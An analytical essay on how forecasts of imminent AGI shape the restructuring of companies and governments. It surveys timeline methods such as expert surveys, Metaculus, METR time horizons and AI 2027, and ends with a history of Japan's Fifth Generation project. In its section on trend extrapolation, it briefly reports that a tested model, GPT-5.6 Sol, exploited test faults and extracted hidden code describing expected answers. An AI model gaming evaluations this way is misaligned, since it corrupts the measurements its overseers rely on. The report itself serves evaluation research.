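# How forecasts of imminent transformative AI affect institutional restructuring

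## What the forecasts claim, and how to tell whether they caused a reorganisation

Over the past decade, several artificial intelligence (AI) companies and governments have reorganised while their leaders said that AI of decisive importance was only years away. A charity moved its research into a company that could take investors' money. A technology firm merged its two AI laboratories. Governments opened offices to test AI systems, then changed the offices' names and duties. The leaders often said they were reorganising because such AI was near, and some surely meant it. But these organisations also had to deal with competitors, investors, scandals and elections, which often lead institutions to reorganise even without a forecast.

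### The terms

*Transformative AI* means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, so either could arrive without the other. AGI might exist for some years before slow-moving firms made much use of it, and a narrower system might transform a great deal. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, though since September 2026 officials in the US executive branch have used the word more loosely for AI of every kind. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better successors with little human guidance. People who expect it tend to expect a short gap between AGI and superintelligence.

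A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The best ones give probabilities for a range of dates. A planner learns far more from a hypothetical forecast of "30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040" than from "AGI by 2030".

AGI is the least clearly defined of these terms. According to the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large AI companies, the term dates from 1997 and was first used in contrast to expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) takes it to mean a system that can do all human intellectual tasks, which is stricter than "most". The AI Now Institute also cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition, $100 billion in profits. A leader who says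 that AGI is three years away is therefore making a different prediction under each definition, and can fall back on another definition without changing the date.

*Institutional restructuring* means a change in an organisation's legal form, ownership, reporting lines, mandate or division into units. A new name alone does not qualify, because everyone keeps the same boss, budget and duties. Some of these changes are harder to undo than others. A chief executive can move a team under a different manager and move it back the next month. Merging two units or dissolving one is harder to reverse, because people leave. Rewriting a public agency's mandate can be harder still, because it may take a minister or a legislature. A change of legal form is usually the hardest to undo, such as when a company becomes a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated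 public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

### Four links between a forecast and a change

A forecast can lead to a reorganisation in at least four ways:

1. Preparation: leaders believe the forecast and rearrange the organisation to be ready.
2. Fear of a rival: leaders may doubt the forecast themselves, but they think a competitor or another country believes it and will act on it.
3. Justification: leaders want the change for other reasons and cite the forecast to defend it.
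4. Self-fulfilment: the forecast attracts money and staff, the organisation grows and changes shape to make use of them, and the growth brings the predicted technology nearer.

These can all be true at once, because board members can vote for the same resolution out of belief, worry or opportunism.

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) explain government restructuring mostly as preparation. They point out that governments broadly agreed in 2020 on what COVID-19 was, but now hold very different views of what AI is, and that each builds institutions to suit its view. Officials who fear large-scale harm set up a testing institute, optimists appoint a minister for AI, and officials who reject talk of imminent danger focus on getting AI into use. The pattern is plausible, but in the British case Nagar and Eaves offer the institute itself as a sign of the worry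 that supposedly produced it. Any government that opens a safety institute will look in hindsight as if it was worried, so showing that the belief came first takes separate evidence.

An organisation can fear a rival without believing the forecast. The AI Now Institute describes this reasoning in companies, where the argument is that if one firm does not build AGI, another will, and in Washington, where the rival is China. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that hype creates the illusion of a closing window of opportunity, so people hurry to act before it shuts. "Illusion" may be too strong, because if enough competitors believe in the window and rush to act, staff and computer chips really do run short.

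### The sociology of expectations

Research on justification and self-fulfilment is much older than the current argument about AI. Sociologists of science call it the sociology of expectations, and they mostly study what people do with a prediction rather than whether it is right. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as looking at the future instead of looking into it.

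Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is an early landmark. It followed promises at three scales: one research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the cycle. Someone offers a diffuse picture of a possible world, and others take it seriously enough to ask what the technology would have to do. Their answer defines a protected space in which a project is funded. The work leads to new promises, and the cycle starts again. Over several rounds the gap between promise and technology may shrink, though not always. The burden of justification does shift, from the backers who first sought funding to any manager who later wants to stop the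 project.

The "protected space" is often an organisational unit, which connects the theory to restructuring. A vision that began as an option becomes a laboratory with a director, a budget and a place on the organisation chart. Borup and Konrad also observe that visions contain scripts, which assign roles to developers, users and others. If the forecast is that whoever has the most computing power will get AGI, the script requires a very rich developer, and a charity that accepts the forecast has a reason to stop being only a charity.

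Sociologists call such expectations "performative", a term that confuses outsiders. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) explains that expectations are performative when people describe a future and others invest or change course because of the description, bringing that future closer. Nobody has to make a promise in the ordinary sense of taking on an obligation. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, summarises the field's ideas. Later writers on AGI cite it for the argument that promising a technology helps create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

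Brown and Michael quote van Lente as saying that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". The first two verbs describe self-fulfilment and the last describes justification. Joly and Le Renard (2021) make a similar pairing in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*. They argue that promises make a new technology look necessary and coordinate the expectations of many people who might otherwise have gone separate ways.

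However, strong promises do not always come true. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, where early confidence gave way to worries about rejection and about diseases crossing between species. Borup and Konrad describe hype-disappointment cycles, in which expectations grow stronger and then, more or less suddenly, stop coordinating people's actions. A promise can also delay the technology it promotes. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of two fields of nanotechnology, found that open-ended promises were very influential in policy debates, while the firms concerned put off investing because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want.

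### AGI talk as a source of authority

Recent critics have applied these ideas to AGI and reached the harsher conclusion that companies gain power by talking about it. The AI Now Institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change that are too distant and vague for anyone to check now. This criticism is much stronger against a company that promises an eventual age of abundance than against one that names a capability and a year, because the more specific forecast can turn out publicly wrong within a few budget cycles.

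The most detailed version is Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman (about a thousand words), and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (about ten thousand). Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each author distances himself from prophecy before making prophecies of his own. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history, although it also results from decisions by particular firms and investors. Each admits to risks without letting them change his optimistic conclusion. Each describes a future that nobody could reach without firms like his own, but hardly mentions his firm. Barkett considers it incomplete, though not wrong, to read such essays simply as a way to keep valuations up and regulators calm. He argues that they also help create the role of authorised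 steward of humanity's future, which the author then appears to have held all along.

If Barkett is right, this matters directly for restructuring, because a steward can ask a board or a government for things that a businessman cannot. But his evidence is limited. He acknowledges that he studied two texts and no readers, so he can show what Altman and Amodei attempt in their essays but not that anyone deferred to them. His reading is also hard to disprove, because he counts both Altman's one-sentence concession to risk and Amodei's long preface against grandiosity as the same move. He does propose a test, which is that a real hedge narrows the claims after it. Yet when Amodei lists five factors that limit how much intelligence can speed up, Barkett grants the effort and then treats the list as a way to make the predictions look calculated. He also attributes the similarity of the essays to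 the two men's shared position, and perhaps to imitation and market pressure, but they may have written similar things because they looked at the same evidence.

The main reply to all these critics is that whether a forecast is useful to the person making it, whether he believes it, and whether it is correct are three separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. An umbrella seller profits from forecasting rain, for example, but it may still rain. Barkett himself says that what he finds in Amodei's essay is not evidence of bad faith.

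Brown and Michael help to explain how a person's forecast can be both sincere and useful to them. They borrow the "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that doubt about a piece of knowledge is high among the people who produce it and among outsiders committed to something else, but low among the users in between. Scientists who run companies seem to break this pattern, since they are close to the uncertainties in the research and still make confident claims. Brown and Michael argue that such people have two roles. They are cautious as researchers, but as entrepreneurs they use their own research to raise money, and they need not feel any contradiction. A confident public forecast from the head of a laboratory is therefore poor evidence of whether he believes or doubts it in his daily work.

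### When hurrying pays

Even someone who sincerely believes the forecasts needs a reason to reorganise now rather than later. Suppose that hurrying a reorganisation causes a loss *C* but avoids a loss *L* if the transition to transformative AI comes early, which has probability *p*. Hurrying is worth it on average if *pL* is greater than *C*. With invented values of *L* = 50 and *C* = 5, in any unit, the break-even probability is 5/50, or 10%.

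A leader who puts the chance of AGI soon at 15% will therefore do the same thing as one who puts it at 90%. A hurried reorganisation shows that the leaders thought the chance was not negligible, but not that they expected AGI soon. Similarly, showing that a forecast was probably wrong is not enough to show that acting on it was foolish.

The calculation is fragile, though, and *L* is its least certain input, because nobody has lived through such a transition and any value is a guess. If *L* is 20, the break-even chance rises to 25%. If *L* is set at five million because the stakes are said to be civilisational, the break-even chance falls to one in a million, and almost any reorganisation passes. This illustrates the AI Now Institute's complaint about an argument that ends all others. One safeguard is to count in *L* only the loss that the particular change would prevent. Moving a team to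 a different vice-president, for example, would prevent little of a civilisational loss.

Reorganising in haste can also leave an organisation with a bad structure that nobody can undo. Let *R* be the loss from living with that structure if the transition does not come early. The condition becomes *pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Setting *R* = 10 raises the break-even chance of an early transition from 10% to 25%. Waiting can also help here, because a leader who waits half a year may learn whether the transition is coming early.

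Rivalry can also make hurrying worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Suppose two companies both put the chance of an early transition at 8%. For each of them *pL* is 4, less than the cost of 5, so neither should hurry. If one hurries anyway and this raises the chance to 12%, *pL* rises to 6 for both companies. The second company should then hurry too, and the first company's haste has become sensible. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they bear a cost that they could have avoided if neither had hurried.

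### Five tests

A single reorganisation may fit all four links, so telling them apart requires evidence that would look different under each. Timing is the simplest place to start. The forecast has to come before the decision, but this rules out very little, because some AI leaders have been predicting AGI within years for so long that almost any change follows a prediction. A recent shift in the forecast is better evidence. If leaders shortened their timelines in spring and reorganised in summer, with no new investor or competitor in between, preparation becomes a serious possible explanation.

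Reasons that people wrote down before the decision deserve more weight than reasons they gave afterwards. Brown and Michael note that people commonly redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. Board minutes, internal emails and early drafts of a plan are harder to adjust in hindsight than an account given in an interview. These records can also be slanted, because executives know that a court may one day read their emails, and some memos are written to persuade a board.

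Rival explanations need the same scrutiny as the forecast, and we can compare them by the details each predicts. If money drove a change of legal form, the new form should give investors what they had asked for, and the date should fit a funding deadline. If an accident or an election drove it, the change should address the accident or suit the winner. But investors may demand a new structure because they believe the forecast, in which case money drove the change and the forecast was an indirect cause.

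Leaders who give up revenue or control to make a change they cannot reverse are probably acting on conviction. A cosmetic change, such as a new name, doesn't show what they believe. Even a permanent conversion is weak evidence of its sponsors' view of AGI if it makes them rich, because the losses fall on someone else.

The most revealing evidence is how leaders respond when the forecast changes. If the expected date moves further away and they slow or reverse the reorganisation, they were probably acting on the date. If they keep the reorganisation and find a new reason for it, the forecast more likely served as a justification. This test works badly for the changes that are hardest to undo, since a converted company will stay converted whatever its directors now think about timelines. Inertia also makes the test less reliable for other changes, because leaders may keep them simply because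 they are already in place.

All five tests fail if a researcher applies them only to organisations that reorganised. In a hypothetical group of twenty organisations, the leaders of ten expect AGI within five years and the leaders of the other ten do not. Six in each group reorganise. A researcher who collects only the reorganisations where leaders believed the forecast will find six, each with a persuasive story, even though the forecast made no difference to how often organisations reorganised. To discover this, the researcher must also study the other fourteen, which include organisations that reorganised for ordinary reasons and organisations that heard the same forecast and changed nothing, like the nanotechnology firms in their waiting games. Expecting AGI soon can itself be a reason not to reorganise. A director who thinks only two years remain may reject a merger that would cause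 six months of confusion at a laboratory, and a list of reorganisations would omit that decision.

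## How timeline forecasts are made and disputed

People who want to know when AGI will arrive can survey experts, consult a forecasting platform, extend a trend, model what happens when AI speeds up AI research, or listen to the heads of AI companies. Nobody can say from experience which method is best, because most forecasters think AGI has yet to arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it. The researchers noticed no consistent bias in the models' errors, but the models may share blind spots.

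### Surveys and platforms

Survey researchers ask many experts how likely a development is by a given date, or when it will reach a given probability, and report the median answer. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have surprised the experts as much as everyone else.

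Knowing a technology well doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like those that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. The 2023 median of 24 years fits that habit, but the habit doesn't explain why the median date moved 13 years earlier, because a forecaster who always answers "in 20 years" moves the date later as time passes.

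The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The report defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These years are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

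On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and revise it later. The platform combines the predictions and scores them when the answer is known. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform needs questions that somebody can settle, so it replaces "AGI" with a list of specific tests, which are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Metaculus users have a good record on short-term questions, but that may not carry over to AGI. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially after debating the risks of AI for months.

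### Extending a trend

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the trend that people now quote most in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It uses the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
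2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *D* days, it reaches a longer length *H* after *D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) days. A convenient starting point is 16 hours in March 2026, roughly METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings.

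The date then depends on the doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Other accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give four months. The original study found about seven months for the period since 2019, taken here as 207 days. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation for an 80% success rate. It starts from the four hours that the technology writer Ramez Naam reports for the same model in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

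| Doubling time | A working month at 50% success | A working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 days (January 2027) | about 480 days (July 2027) |
| Four months | about 410 days (spring 2027) | about 660 days (around the start of 2028) |
| 207 days | about 700 days (February 2028) | about 1,110 days (spring 2029) |

All six dates come from the same model and the same method, yet they span more than two years.

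The calculation also goes well beyond what METR could measure at the time. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the calculation starts at the edge of the reliable range and ends at ten times that length. In January METR had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. A strong model fails few of the tasks, and with so few failures METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate falls. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests in November, and Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones.

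Forecasts depend most on where the trend line starts, and less on errors in the starting horizon. In March METR (2026) estimated that noise in the task lengths might make the 50% horizons of the best models about 30% too high, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut adds half a doubling, which delays the forecast date of a working-month horizon by about 46 days at the fastest rate and 107 at the slowest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found a similar pattern. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecaster who thinks that progress really sped up in 2024 will start the trend line there and use a doubling time of 89 days, while one who thinks 2024 and 2025 were a lucky stretch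 will use seven months, and their forecasts will be 400 days apart.

Cheating makes newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

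### Why half the time is not good enough

An AI system with a month-long horizon at 50% success would fail about half of its month-long tasks, so a company could not count on getting a month's work back finished. If a project has five stages and the system has a 50% chance of completing each, it finishes the whole project about 3% of the time. At 80% per stage, it finishes about a third of the time. Someone also has to find out which attempts failed, and checking a month of unfamiliar work can take a long time.

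Retrying a failed task doesn't always help. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, which would need many more tasks.

The people who set the human times also knew little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need far longer than a colleague familiar with the code. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier tasks. Outside programming, METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about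 two minutes.

Models also seem to be weak at judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement because a researcher has to choose which experiment is worth running as well as write the code for it.

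### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Trend lines leave out the possibility that AI systems will change the trend by doing AI research, so forecasters who want to include it build a model with a feedback loop. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of research, so that a normal year of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress produces models that double the speed again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the total never exceeds twelve months. If the remaining problems instead get harder at the same rate as the help improves, each year's worth keeps taking six months. The two cases differ only in how quickly research gets harder, and nobody knows that rate.

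Two models have been especially influential. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power would match the human brain and when a developer could afford it, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Analysts who put newer data into similar models get about 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, he found that under a wide range of assumptions, AI might go from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace human researchers in only a few years. They also note that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has systematically replicated either model.

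Measurements from inside a company could narrow this down. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it information about its training methods, its computing power and the performance of its unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

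Outsiders can't check this very well. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR warned that the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

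### *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast built on such a loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company trains AI systems that become expert programmers in early 2027, uses them to automate its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. This rests on three assumptions: that time horizons keep growing at least as fast as they had recently, that long horizons in programming are enough to automate most AI research, and that research speeds up greatly once it is automated.

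The accompanying timelines model gave considerable weight to a curve that bends upwards, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. A reasonable argument for this curve is that someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one. But if the first doubling takes four months, any number of doublings fits within 40 months. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, an AI model would reach a working month in 12 months, a working year in 21, and a thousand years of work in 33. With a constant four months per doubling, reaching a thousand years would take 68 months. The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 that such a curve produces an early date from almost any starting horizon. METR had also compared curve shapes on models released up to March 2025, and a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity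 by a fixed date.

The authors accepted some of the criticism and published a new model in December 2025. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. By then, Kokotajlo had moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030, as Sarma and colleagues record.

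In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario. Asked about a pause in AI development, he wondered whether China would pause too. The scenario was a warning about racing to build AI, and Vance took it seriously without concluding that the United States should slow down.

In November 2026 two commentators compared the scenario with new evidence and came to opposite conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used METR's figure for Anthropic and found that actual progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI systems in their ordinary work. The systems reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure was adjusted for unclear instructions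 and faulty tools. He calculated that the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

These findings can both be right, because help on thousands of short tasks might double the speed of a company's research. Naam also acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones. A hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each, so a constant gap would delay the scenario without refuting it. Naam replies that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is his best argument, but the mix of tasks may have changed. If researchers give better models harder or vaguer work, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

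### What company leaders know

Leaders of AI companies make the boldest predictions. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected several in August 2026. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the singularity, the point at which machines speed up their own development, had already begun. Anthropic thought its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Companies also use such forecasts as goals, as OpenAI does with its dates for an automated researcher.

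These leaders see models months before release, which gives them information that other forecasters lack and can change an estimate. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 times for its acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate on Anthropic's index was 1.9, which was higher, according to Infobae, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Being close to the work can also mislead people. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An earlier METR experiment, which Sarma and colleagues describe, also gave good reason to doubt such estimates. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

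The leaders have a clear commercial interest in these forecasts, since a company that expects to build AGI soon can ask investors for far more money than one that expects to sell office software. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. By 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues treat this spending as a real signal that the forecasts may be right, because the firms are risking their own money, but they note that the evidence is partly circular. The biggest spenders often make the most aggressive forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts seem to support each other. Fear of a rival can also drive the spending.

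### Different definitions and different speeds

Many of these forecasters are answering different questions. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar evidence and gives a range of dates, which the table lists alongside the other forecasts.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, late 2025 | AGI | about 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI passes the platform's own tests | about 2033 |
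| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | AI matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming AGI before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

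Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Different views of how fast AI is improving can't explain the 69-year gap, because both answers came from the same survey. Some of the gap reflects the time employers would need to adopt the machines, and some probably reflects the wording, since phrasing alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years. Even careful readers lose track of the definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming people at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person.

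A similar dispute arose over whether an existing model counted as AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later decide AGI had arrived at about that time, perhaps with that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the reply from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test on which Astra scored 99.9% with special software and 62.7% without it. The foundation did not accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the test's closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

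Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress even when they answer the same question, so differing definitions can't explain all of their disagreement. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

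Much of the dispute over timelines is about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach AGI. People who think so point out that performance has improved predictably with computing power and data over many orders of magnitude. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, reply that language models have no working model of the physical world and can't plan, so AGI needs a different design. Human text suitable for training may also run out between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more to see whether the models can handle problems unlike anything in their training.

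Other forecasters agree on how soon AI will reach a given capability but disagree on how soon it will affect the economy. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show large gains in productivity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

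### Planning for a range

Sarma and colleagues advise governments and companies to stop asking for a date and to prepare for a range of futures. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They treat the general move towards earlier dates as good evidence, because surveys, platforms and models all show it, but they give specific dates a low rating. They may overstate how independent these methods are, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers watch the same product launches and read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared networks and incentives can lead to shared mistakes.

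They advise separating decisions that depend on the date from those that don't. People who can test AI systems will be useful to a government whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but strict emergency rules make sense only if AGI is close. For decisions that depend on the date, they recommend agreeing in advance on events that would require a review, such as AI systems independently finishing software projects of several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They don't want the response to be automatic, because people will dispute what any milestone means when it comes.

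Preparing for everything is expensive, and rules written for an early AGI could burden small firms and discourage useful research if AGI arrives late. Sarma and colleagues also admit that if AGI is only one to four years away, as some company leaders say, much of the preparation they recommend would come too late.

Forecasts have changed what some officials say. In 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the current EU budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected this in 2026. Her new date was closer to those given by the heads of AI companies than to the median of any survey.

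Whether forecasts change decisions is harder to establish. In 2024 Predd, Chessen and Smith of RAND ran wargames in which participants had to recommend policies for the arrival of AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the recommendations "varied dramatically" with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This supports the idea that beliefs about timing affect policy, but wargame participants don't risk a real budget or have to move real staff. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers outside such exercises have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would make it more or less likely. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone of this kind led to a dramatic change in policy.

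## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programmes it provoked, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented Japanese and foreign specialists with a ten-year plan for the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project, which would build computers that reasoned over large stores of knowledge. The four earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Many people abroad took the plan as a forecast that Japan would lead the computer industry by the 1990s. Within four years, companies and governments in the United States and Europe had set up several new organisations in response.

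### What Japan planned

The project's designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by proving the answers from them. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carla's parent and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Ann is Carla's grandparent. A step like this is called a logical inference, and a typical workstation of the time made about 100,000 of them a second. MITI wanted a prototype that would run many processors in parallel to make between 100 million and a billion a second. The plan allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for the complete system.

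In 1982 MITI and Japanese computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the Fifth Generation project. Most of the staff were on temporary assignment from the companies, according to *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, one of several evaluations that researchers wrote afterwards. These staff usually stayed for three years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports about 100 young engineers and spending of ¥54 billion ($417 million) over the ten years. For comparison, IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

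ICOT's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, describes a flexible arrangement in which each stage was planned in detail at the end of the previous one and the budget depended on results. ICOT did change its programming language after a visiting researcher, Ehud Shapiro, invented a new one there in 1982. However, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* criticises MITI for fixing the project's length, phases, milestones and hardware in advance, which suits industrial development better than basic research. ICOT could revise its methods, but it would have struggled to decide in the fifth year that Japan didn't need a special machine.

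Japan had reasons for the project besides market share. A draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) explains that many people, including many Japanese, thought the country had relied too heavily on imported science, and that this hurt its self-respect and threatened its technological independence. Shapiro wrote in 1983 that the project was part of Japan's effort to lead the computer industry, and that its original research would answer the charge that Japan only used other people's ideas.

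### Why the forecast travelled

MITI had a good record. Japan had already become a leader in steel, cars and consumer electronics, and its companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. The chip market could worry even an American manufacturer who knew nothing about logic programming.

The strongest warning came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to take over another American invention, AI, and their language suggested that only one country's computer industry could survive. Creative Computing (1984), a magazine for computer users, printed the most excited version of the argument, in which Japan would package and sell knowledge as other countries sold energy or food, and existing computers were "no more than bicycles" beside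 the new machines.

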